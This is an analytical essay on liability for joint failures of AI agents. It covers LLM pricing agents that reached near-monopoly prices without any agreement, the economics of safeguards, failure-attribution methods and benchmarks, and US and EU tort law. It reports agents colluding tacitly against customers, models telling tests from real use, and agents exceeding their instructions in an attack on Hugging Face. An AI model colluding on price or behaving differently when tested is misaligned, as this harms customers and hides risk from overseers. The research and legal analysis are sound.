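Sellers who agree to keep prices high usually break the law, but high prices can also emerge without an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two competing sellers a pricing agent each and told the agents to maximise long-term profit. Each agent could see past prices but could not message the other, and the instructions did not mention cooperation or price wars. Prices still rose quickly above the level that competition would produce. The result held with GPT-5.2, a newer model than those in the main experiments.

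Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. Both were higher when the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal than when they mentioned selling more by charging less. To find out why, the researchers reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text from another run that advised against starting a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so a fear of price wars, or at least text expressing that fear, was part of the cause of the higher prices.

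Real competitors may buy their pricing agents from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four sellers and four models, each the cheapest its developer offered. Every product cost 1.00 to make. Competitive sellers would have charged 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would have charged 2.05. At 2.05, about 24% of potential customers would buy nothing, compared with 2% at 1.33.

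Lee measured collusion by profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ is profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. The table adds a second index for customers, which is 1 when they do as well as under competition and 0 when they do as badly as under monopoly. Each row averages the last 50 rounds from each of 20 runs of 200 rounds.

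| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Customer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The GPT sellers made little profit because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Customers did worse than they would have under a monopoly, but an investigator looking only at profits might have thought the market was competitive.

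Customers bear this harm, either as counterparties who buy but cannot see how the sellers' agents respond to one another, or as bystanders who give up and buy nothing. A seller testing its own agent would count the result as a success, because the agent earns more. Testing an agent only against copies of itself would also mislead. DeepSeek sellers reached an index of 0.24 in a market of their own and 0.87 in a market shared with Gemini sellers. In the shared market, DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 while Gemini sellers charged 1.85, and DeepSeek sellers made the larger profit although Gemini sellers had kept the price up.

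Lee's exact numbers will soon be out of date, since the study used one set of instructions and small models with their reasoning turned down. The effects of mixing models are also uncertain, because most of them lose statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. The clearest exception is that the market with one model of each kind was less collusive than the average single-model market.

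Other evidence suggests that high prices depend on details an operator can change. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price each round kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and chose a spread of possible prices every 25 or 50 rounds moved close to the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history made the most difference. They conclude that an auditor has to examine how a company deploys an agent, as well as the agent's instructions and model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller cares less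 about future profits than another, because that seller has more to gain from undercutting now.

Regulators can use these findings, but sellers have little reason to act on them. A seller that hides rivals' prices from its agent may lose profit, and the customers who benefit don't pay it for doing so.

### Two operators and a million-dollar loss

A numerical example shows how far private decisions can fall short. Two operators' agents can together cause a loss of $1,000,000 in a year. Each operator can buy one safeguard for $30,000 a year, and each safeguard lowers the chance of failure.

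| Safeguards bought | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| One | 7% | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Two | 3% | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |

The expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by $1,000,000. The first safeguard reduces it by $50,000 and the second by a further $40,000. Each saves more than the $30,000 it costs, so someone who owned both businesses and bore the whole loss would buy both safeguards.

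If each operator bears half the loss, each does better by not buying a safeguard, whatever the other does. If neither has one, an operator that buys one pays $30,000 to lower its own expected loss by $25,000, so it is $5,000 worse off. If the other operator already has one, buying a second lowers the buyer's expected loss by only $20,000, so it is $10,000 worse off. Neither therefore buys, and each has an expected cost of $60,000. If both had bought, each would have had an expected cost of $45,000, made up of $15,000 for its half of the loss and $30,000 for its safeguard.

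Even if both operators know this and promise each other to buy, each has a reason to break the promise unless there is a contract or some way to check. If only one buys, its expected cost is $65,000 and the other's is $35,000, which is less than either would pay if both bought.

The general condition is that an operator buys a safeguard only if its own share of the saving exceeds the cost:

$$s\,(p_0 - p_1)\,L > c$$

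Here $L$ is the size of the loss, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of failure without and with the safeguard, $c$ is the safeguard's cost, and $s$ is the share of the loss that the operator expects to bear. The safeguard is worth buying for everyone taken together if the condition holds with $s = 1$. In the example, an operator would buy the first safeguard only if it expected to bear more than 60% of the loss, and the second only if it expected to bear more than 75%. Any liability rule for such cases has to deal with the fact that two operators who simply divide one loss cannot both bear more than 75% of it.

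A half is a generous assumption for $s$ when the victim is an outsider. If a bystander bears the whole loss, as the flower wholesaler did, $s$ is zero for both operators. The bystander then faces an expected loss of $120,000, which $60,000 of safeguards would have cut to $30,000. Even a legal right to full payment may not bring $s$ back to a half. If victims can identify the operators and prove their case only one time in four, each operator's share falls to 12.5%, and the first safeguard is worth $6,250 to the operator that buys it.

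### What the calculation needs

A supplier can quote the price of a safeguard, but the size of the loss from a failure is harder to find because outsiders often have no one to report their losses to. The operator's share of that loss depends on contracts, courts and whether victims can trace the failure.

The probability of joint failure is the hardest figure to obtain. Two operators cannot derive it from their separate failure rates, because it also depends on how their systems' errors overlap and how the agents respond to each other, which isolated tests do not measure. Even tests of a single agent have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour could go unnoticed before release.

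Waiting for real failures takes too long. To tell a 12% yearly chance of failure from a 7% chance with the usual statistical confidence, someone would have to watch about 530 pairs of operators without a safeguard and 530 with one for a year. The pairs would have to be similar and all report their failures honestly. Agents and models would probably change before the year was over.

A quicker method is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts considered AI users and the general public most exposed, and they put most responsibility for addressing the risks on developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. This supports the idea that the people who can reduce a risk are often not the people who suffer from it. However,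 the survey's probabilities concern catastrophes across whole societies, and the paper describes them as summaries of expert belief. A haulier cannot use them to estimate how likely its agent is to damage a bridge.

An operator that doesn't know the exact probability of failure can still work out how large a reduction would justify a safeguard's cost. Dividing the $30,000 cost by the $1,000,000 loss gives 3 percentage points. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of joint failure by more than that benefits everyone together, but an operator that bears half the loss needs a reduction of more than 6 points to gain. In the example, the two safeguards achieve 5 and 4 points, so both would benefit everyone together but not the operator that pays. If all the chances of failure were ten times smaller, the reductions would be 0.5 and 0.4 points, and neither safeguard would be worth its price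 to anyone. A rough estimate is enough to tell these two cases apart.

The two operators could get such an estimate by running their agents together in a shared test, with a simulated shortage or a wrong weight introduced on purpose. Hammond and colleagues recommend simulations of interacting agents, along with research into how well the results match real use. The pricing experiments show that researchers can already run thousands of rounds between competing agents and change one feature at a time. But a shared test is also a safeguard that costs money. An operator that pays for it alone avoids only its own share of the losses that the test prevents, and its competitor learns just as much without paying.

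## Tracing a joint failure to the parties behind it

An operator that expects to go unidentified has little reason to buy a safeguard. An investigator acting for the flower wholesaler would have to obtain records from three companies, work out which agent did what and for whom, and put the events in order before asking which of them caused the blocked road.

| Step | Records needed | Who holds them |
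|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Every party's log for the period, with the instructions, settings and model version then in use | Each operator and the platform; sometimes the developer, if it keeps requests to its model |
| Link actions to agents, and agents to operators | An identifier on each action, and a register that connects it to a company | The operator, the platform and whoever runs the register |
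| Rebuild the hand-offs | What each agent received, what it sent, and when | The sender and the receiver, one side each |
| Test which acts mattered | Everything each agent could read when it acted, and a working copy of the system | The operators; the developer controls the model |

### Getting the records

An investigator first has to preserve the evidence, because companies delete old logs. RubyGems took four months to learn whose agents had attacked it, and by then a firm that kept logs for only 90 days would have deleted those from the attack. An operator may also change its agent's instructions soon after a failure, so the investigator needs a copy of the old ones.

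A company could also alter its log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a log that only accepts additions. Each entry names the agent, model, time and tool, and includes a hash of the data sent to the tool, which is a short code that changes if the data changes. The entries form a chain, so a later edit or a deletion from the middle breaks it. This protects the log better from agents and intruders than from the company, which holds the signing key and could rebuild the whole chain undetected unless an outsider kept a copy of its latest state. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before it runs and creating a tamper-evident record added less than ten milliseconds of delay.

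For the second step, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each copy of an agent its own permanent identifier. With a log that recorded only the model, no one could have told apart the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

An identifier must also lead back to somebody who can answer for the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that every agent in a chain can present a valid identity to the next while nothing connects the last action to the person whose request started it. The paper cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Strata sells identity software, so the figure deserves some caution.

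Signatures can make such a chain harder to fake. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares several ways of signing a hand-off between companies. If only the receiving company signs, anyone who steals its key can invent a hand-off from a company that never agreed to one. If the sending company must sign too, this forgery fails. A valid signature proves who released a message, but the message may still be harmful.

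Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of each hand-off so that the sequence can be rebuilt, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more detailed list of fields, including identifying numbers for the whole job, the current task and the task that called it. An investigator can use these numbers to trace a chain of delegation from the last task back to the first. Summaries can destroy this information. *SARC* (2026) warns that a workflow which condenses several agents' work into "the agent decided X" no longer distinguishes a delegated decision from one the agent made by itself.

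Such records would miss the most important link in the tray case. The ranking agent never called the purchasing agent and influenced it only through the "selling fast" mark on a public listing, so there was no calling task to record. The investigator would need the listing as the purchasing agent saw it, and would have to use the times of sales and changes in the mark to match each change to an earlier sale.

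But timestamps from different companies are unreliable evidence. If the marketplace's clock ran three minutes slow, its log could show the mark going up before the sale that triggered it. Burgess (2026) notes in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists have argued for decades about how to order events across separate systems. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard yet ensures that three companies' logs agree or even use compatible formats.

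### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies are often least willing to share the records that are most useful for tracing a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs and kept, for each one, the full text that every agent received, its instructions and tools, and the system's code. In the tray case, such a record would contain the ready-meal maker's stock levels and the supplier's discount rules, which each firm could use against the other in their next negotiation. Logs from agents that serve the public would also contain customers' messages, most of which have nothing to do with the failure.

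Companies could partly solve this by exchanging hashes at each hand-off and keeping the contents to themselves. In a dispute, an independent expert could then inspect the contents in confidence and check whether they match the hashes. A plain hash does not hide a predictable message, though. A rival who suspects an order was for between one and fifty lorry-loads can compute all fifty hashes and see which fits. Adding a secret random number to each message before hashing it prevents this.

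Permanent identifiers create a different privacy problem, because if an agent uses the same one everywhere, the marketplaces and suppliers it deals with can pool what they know about the company behind it. A register could instead issue a separate identifier for each counterparty and reveal the operator's name only after an incident. But a victim would then need whoever runs the register to agree that an incident had occurred.

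### When removing one act changes nothing

Once the sequence is clear, the usual test of causation is the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The acts of all three agents in the tray case meet this test.

The test fails when there were more errors than were necessary to cause the harm. Suppose a farm's agent, A, misreads a sensor and reports that a waterlogged field is dry. Two contractors' agents, B and C, each start a pump without checking a rain gauge, as they should have. The water fills a neighbour's cellar, which either pump could have filled alone. The flooding required A's error and an error by either B or C, but all three agents made one.

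The cellar would have stayed dry without A's error. If only one of the contractors, B or C, had avoided its error, the other's pump would still have filled the cellar. The but-for test identifies A as a cause but clears each contractor because the other was also careless, even though the cellar would have stayed dry if both had checked their gauges.

The test also requires deciding what would have happened instead. "Without B's error" might mean that B checked the gauge, or that the farm hired another contractor whose agent would have made the same mistake. Agents built on language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If the harm occurs in 90 of 100 reruns with the error left in and in 30 of 100 with it corrected, the error raised the chance of harm by 60 percentage points. That is useful evidence, but it does not provide the yes-or-no answer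 the test requires.

### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value* is another way to divide causation. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and the same arithmetic works for losses. The calculation adds the errors one at a time and assigns the whole harm to the error that completes it. Each error's share is the average of what it is assigned across every possible order. These orders need not match what happened.

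| Order of arrival | Error that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is two thirds. B and C complete it in one order each, so each has a share of one sixth. In general, party $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

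$N$ is the set of all $n$ parties, and $S$ is any group of them that excludes $i$. The function $v(S)$ is 1 if that group's errors would have been enough to cause the harm and 0 if not. The square bracket is $i$'s marginal contribution, which is the difference its error makes when added to the errors of $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the parties in which the members of $S$, and no others, come before $i$.

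The calculation requires an answer for every combination of parties, and each answer is a guess or a simulation of something that never happened. The number of combinations rises from eight with three parties to 1,024 with ten. The result also depends on which parties are included. If a third careless contractor had run a pump that could have filled the cellar by itself, A's share would rise to three quarters and B's would fall to one twelfth, although B did the same thing.

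A share of causation differs from a share of blame, because $v$ records only whether a set of errors was enough to cause the harm. The farm would still get two thirds if A's sensor had failed in a way that nobody could have detected, and the contractors would still get a sixth each if they had switched off the gauge check to save time. In the tray case, each firm gets a third even though all three gave their agents sensible instructions. Blame also depends on what each party knew, what it was supposed to check and how cheaply it could have prevented the harm. Turning blame into payments requires a further rule.

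Other principles divide responsibility for the same flood differently. Burgess argues that whoever receives a message is responsible for choosing to act on it, which suggests that the two contractors that accepted A's report are responsible. Chen and colleagues used a similar convention when labelling failures. They blamed an agent that missed an error it was supposed to catch, because the system could still have recovered until then. The contractors might bear most of the responsibility under either principle, whereas the Shapley value assigns them a combined third. Burgess's principle is hard on a receiver that cannot check a message, such as the haulier that had nobody to reweigh the cargo.

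### How well automated attribution works

Reading logs by hand is slow. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts took about half an hour to label the failures in each log, and the logs averaged 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can do the job.

A common test since 2025 has been Who&When, a collection of 184 logs from failed runs by teams of agents. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and a model has to find both. *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 50.8% of short logs, which averaged nine steps, and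 in 35.7% of long ones, which averaged 29. It named the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs and 82.1% of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 long logs, so a single log would move the result by 3.6 points.

Better methods help, as do better models. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first had a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace errors along those links. In one log, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared that ranking with a second one but left out a film, and at step 19 the team gave a wrong count. The links led back to step 16, where the agent had the right information available but misused it.

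The table gives some of the best results alongside a test with incomplete logs. TraceElephant is the collection that Chen and colleagues built.

| Test set | Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Deng and colleagues' method | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Full logs, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
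| Who&When Pro | 12,326, of which 300 tested | Deng and colleagues' method | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The gap between full logs and outputs alone is the most relevant result for joint failures, because a company investigating by itself has the full record of its own agent but only the outputs of everyone else's. Reruns added less, since full logs alone identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. All the TraceElephant figures in the table also assume that the investigator knows what the correct result would have been. Long logs are another problem. On Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step only 17.2% of the time, and a night of trading between agents could easily run to thousands of steps.

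The high scores on *Who&When Pro* need careful interpretation because its errors were injected, and injected errors can leave traces. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers replayed the start of a successful run, injected an error, and kept the run only if the error turned success into failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that used the words of one step at a time and could not compare steps. It found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the agent systems. Models trained on one system's labels scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most nine points, so Deng and colleagues' result may well reflect real tracing. Real failures could still be harder to trace than injected ones.

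These test sets also differ from a joint failure in more basic ways. They mostly contain agents that work together on one task and leave a single log, and the failure is a wrong answer or an unfinished job that harms no outsider. Most also build in the but-for test. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. A is the only possible answer under that definition in the flooded cellar example.

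In the Aegis test set, a model must name every faulty agent in a conversation. Xu and Gao report that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right group 20.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and its score depended heavily on the marking scheme. When partly correct answers earned credit, it did no better than a rule that blames every agent.

### Failures with no single culprit

In and colleagues doubt that most failures have one right answer. They gave 289 logs to three experts, who separately marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One expert might expect them to search the web first, while another might accept writing code first. The researchers therefore rank steps by number of votes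 instead of blaming a single one.

Some of that disagreement may come from the task, since three people who mark every faulty step in a long log will each overlook some. Chen and colleagues asked their experts for only one responsible agent and one decisive step per run. Before any discussion, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Experts can therefore often agree on who was responsible when they must name only one agent, though this restriction may hide a second or third cause.

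Burgess thinks investigators are lucky to find a single culprit and more often have to settle on a compromise among several parties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the owner of a system or whoever approves its actions. For example, the tray marketplace could agree to answer for any loop on its site, whichever agent started it. The flower wholesaler would then know whom to approach without obtaining three companies' logs, but whether the wholesaler could make the marketplace pay would still depend on the law.

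## What present law says about who must pay

The flower wholesaler lost money although its premises were undamaged, so its claim would be hard to win in most legal systems. The farm's neighbour, whose cellar flooded after three agents made errors, has an easier claim. Following both claims through the law as of December 2026 helps separate the problems that AI creates from those that any victim of a careless business would face.

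Neither victim can use the contract rules that settle many disputes over agents. Dickinson Wright points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an order can bind a company even if only its software placed it. That rule helps the tray supplier. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, helps customers. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts. The decision covers a company's own chatbot and its own customer, not outsiders or several companies' systems, and it binds no court in the places discussed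 below.

### American negligence law and lost money

American accident law is mostly state law. California law starts from a general duty to use ordinary care in managing one's property, which the California Legislature restated in its analysis of a 2025 bill on AI. To win a negligence claim, the wholesaler must show that a firm owed it ordinary care, failed to take that care, and so caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

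American courts generally refuse compensation in negligence to people who lost money without any injury to their bodies or property. Judges worry that one accident could otherwise lead to endless claims. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods* (2001), New York's highest court rejected the claim of a delicatessen that lost weeks of trade after part of an office tower collapsed and the city closed the surrounding streets. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where local businesses had lost customers during a long leak.

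The wholesaler would reply that its flowers rotted, and that rotten flowers are damaged property. The three firms would say that nobody touched the flowers and that the delay only made them impossible to sell. Courts could accept either argument, and $90,000 depends on which one they accept. The neighbour's claim doesn't raise this question, because water damaged a house.

Both victims still have to show that a firm was careless, which depends partly on what it should have foreseen. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, and that businesses should know about harm from agents exceeding their instructions because such incidents have been published. California makes a similar argument against OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment,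 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This argument suits break-ins better than the tray case, where the agents did not exceed their instructions. The wholesaler would need evidence that a sensible marketplace operator in 2026 would have known about loops between trading agents.

The wholesaler might also use California's other theory, public nuisance. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An obstructed public road is one of the oldest examples of a public nuisance. But a private claimant, unlike the state, must have suffered harm different in kind from everyone else's. The delicatessen in New York lost on this point too, because the whole neighbourhood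 had lost trade. A court might find that the wholesaler's rotten flowers were different in kind from the losses of the hardware firms that fill its estate, or it might find that they were only a more severe result of the same delay.

### Defective products and harmful combinations

Under American product liability law, the maker or seller of a defective product can be strictly liable, and bystanders can also bring claims. Whether an AI agent is a product is unsettled. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed but did not decide whether they should succeed.

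Claims by this route can be brought against the developers, or whoever sold the finished agents, but not against the ready-meal maker, which only used one. They also require a defect. The purchasing agent bought ahead when trays looked scarce, as its operator had told it to, and a developer would say it worked properly. An agent that misreads a sensor, or starts a pump without checking the rain gauge, is more likely to count as defective.

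American courts have rules about components for cases that involve several products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of case law, the maker of a component is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating a sound component into a product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. Srinivasan objects that these rules assume somebody chose fixed parts in advance. When one agent picks another during a task, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

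The tray case doesn't even involve an assembled product, only three separate products that influence each other. A closer precedent is *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), about valves and pumps used with other companies' asbestos parts on a warship. California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it took a substantial part in creating a harmful combined use. A developer that designs its sales agent to work with rival companies' purchasing agents may meet the second condition. Extending the asbestos ruling to AI agents would be a considerable stretch, but a court could hear the argument without a new statute.

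### Whose act was it?

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. However, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright, and an instrument cannot commit a wrong for which its user is then vicariously liable. The firm concludes that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", but this overstates the user's liability for negligence. A driver is not usually liable for brakes that fail without warning, and by the same logic a farm would be liable for its agent's error only if it had been careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent.

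In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The defendant can still raise other defences, dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The bill's author called the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

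Srinivasan complains that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defense that its AI acted by itself. By the statute's wording, all three lose it, because each used AI. The more serious gap is that each company can still blame the others. The supplier, for example, can say that the buyer's agent placed absurd orders and the marketplace's agent encouraged them. Section 1714.46 allows this as evidence about causation and comparative fault, but contains no rule for dividing the loss.

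In August 2026, a federal appeals court in California also had to decide whether an AI agent's actions count as its user's or its developer's. Amazon wanted to keep the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of its store. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the result depended on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person".

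On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The ruling Amazon challenged only lifted a temporary ban, and the lawsuit returned to the lower court.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* should not help developers much when bystanders sue them, though they will probably cite it. The court expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid tort claims over what the assistant does, and negligence does not depend on who "accessed" a computer. The facts would also be different for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts other companies directly. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. Some developers may therefore move their agents onto customers' machines for legal reasons, even though this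 would not improve safety.

The ruling leaves users more exposed than developers. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's users stand legally if Perplexity itself is not liable. The court noted that Amazon can still restrict users through its terms of service. Goldman also expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users, without a clear line for when the provider itself counts as having acted.

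### Collecting from one firm or all three

Suppose the wholesaler overcomes the obstacle to recovering lost money and proves that the marketplace was careless to allow unlimited repeat orders, but cannot prove anything against the buyer or the supplier. In California, when the separate acts of several wrongdoers combine to cause one indivisible loss, each is liable for all of the economic part. Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, limited each defendant's liability to its own share only for non-economic harm such as pain. The marketplace would therefore owe the full $90,000, and could recover part of it from the other two only if they were also liable.

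This weakens one of Srinivasan's arguments. She writes that without a record of every hand-off, a victim will find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court will have no basis for dividing fault. But a Californian victim with an economic loss does not need a court to divide fault before it can recover. It only has to prove that one careless firm with enough money to pay contributed to the harm, and the firms can argue over their shares afterwards. Her argument is stronger in the many states that have replaced joint liability with several liability, wholly or in part. There the marketplace could reduce its bill by $30,000 by showing that the buyer deserved a third of the blame, and the wholesaler would have to collect that $30,000 from the buyer.

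This rule also helps the neighbour. Either contractor's pump alone could have flooded the cellar, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats each of two such acts as a cause, so neither contractor can avoid liability by blaming the other. But a business that hires independent contractors is not usually liable for their carelessness, so to recover from the farm, the neighbour would have to prove that the farm itself was careless.

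### What Congress has proposed

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the bill's main terms. An operator would fall under the hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit or attempt hacking offences.

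The word "recklessly" is awkward here because software is not aware of risk and so cannot disregard it. A court would have to decide whose awareness counts. Hawley's own outline avoided this problem by proposing liability for companies that design agents recklessly and for users who deploy them recklessly, as reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still writing "if it passes" about the bill, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If Congress did enact the bill, it would help victims of break-ins but not the wholesaler or the neighbour, whose losses didn't involve hacking.

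Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a separate bill about access and non-discriminatory transfer, despite the similar name. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner formally introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Two other proposals are more relevant to the bystander's problem. The AI LEAD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee attributes to Senators Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI companies. A House Democrat also released a draft on 7 October meant to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

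### The European Union's new product law

The European Union has gone further than Congress, at least for people like the neighbour. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, so developers of AI systems are manufacturers and strictly liable for damage that a defect causes. The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

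That date excludes most of the agents in use in December 2026. Older agents fall under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. But agents change often, and under the new Directive's recitals, a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as placing it on the market again. An agent from the spring of 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update.

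Member states also had until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. A victim has to check whether their country did so, because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, the neighbour could only ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or try to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

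Several of the Directive's rules suit joint failures surprisingly well:

- In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection (Article 7). A developer cannot treat other companies' agents as somebody else's concern.
- If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them (Article 12).
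- A company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage (Article 13).
- A contract cannot exclude or limit liability to the victim (Article 15).

Suppose the neighbour's repairs cost €30,000, and a court finds that one contractor's agent was defective because it started pumps without checking the gauge. The agent's developer owes the neighbour the full €30,000, even if the farm's faulty reading and the other contractor's pump contributed to the damage. The developer can try to recover money from others who share liability.

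The Directive also makes it somewhat easier to get records. Once the neighbour has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence (Article 9). The disclosure has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the neighbour has shown that the defect or link is likely (Article 10). The developer may try to rebut either presumption.

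But Article 9 applies to the defendant, who in a product claim is usually the developer. Much of the evidence is in the logs of the farm and the contractors, which are operators. The Directive does not make a company liable merely for using a defective agent. If a contractor itself had switched off the gauge check, the agent might not be defective, and the neighbour would need to sue the contractor under ordinary national law.

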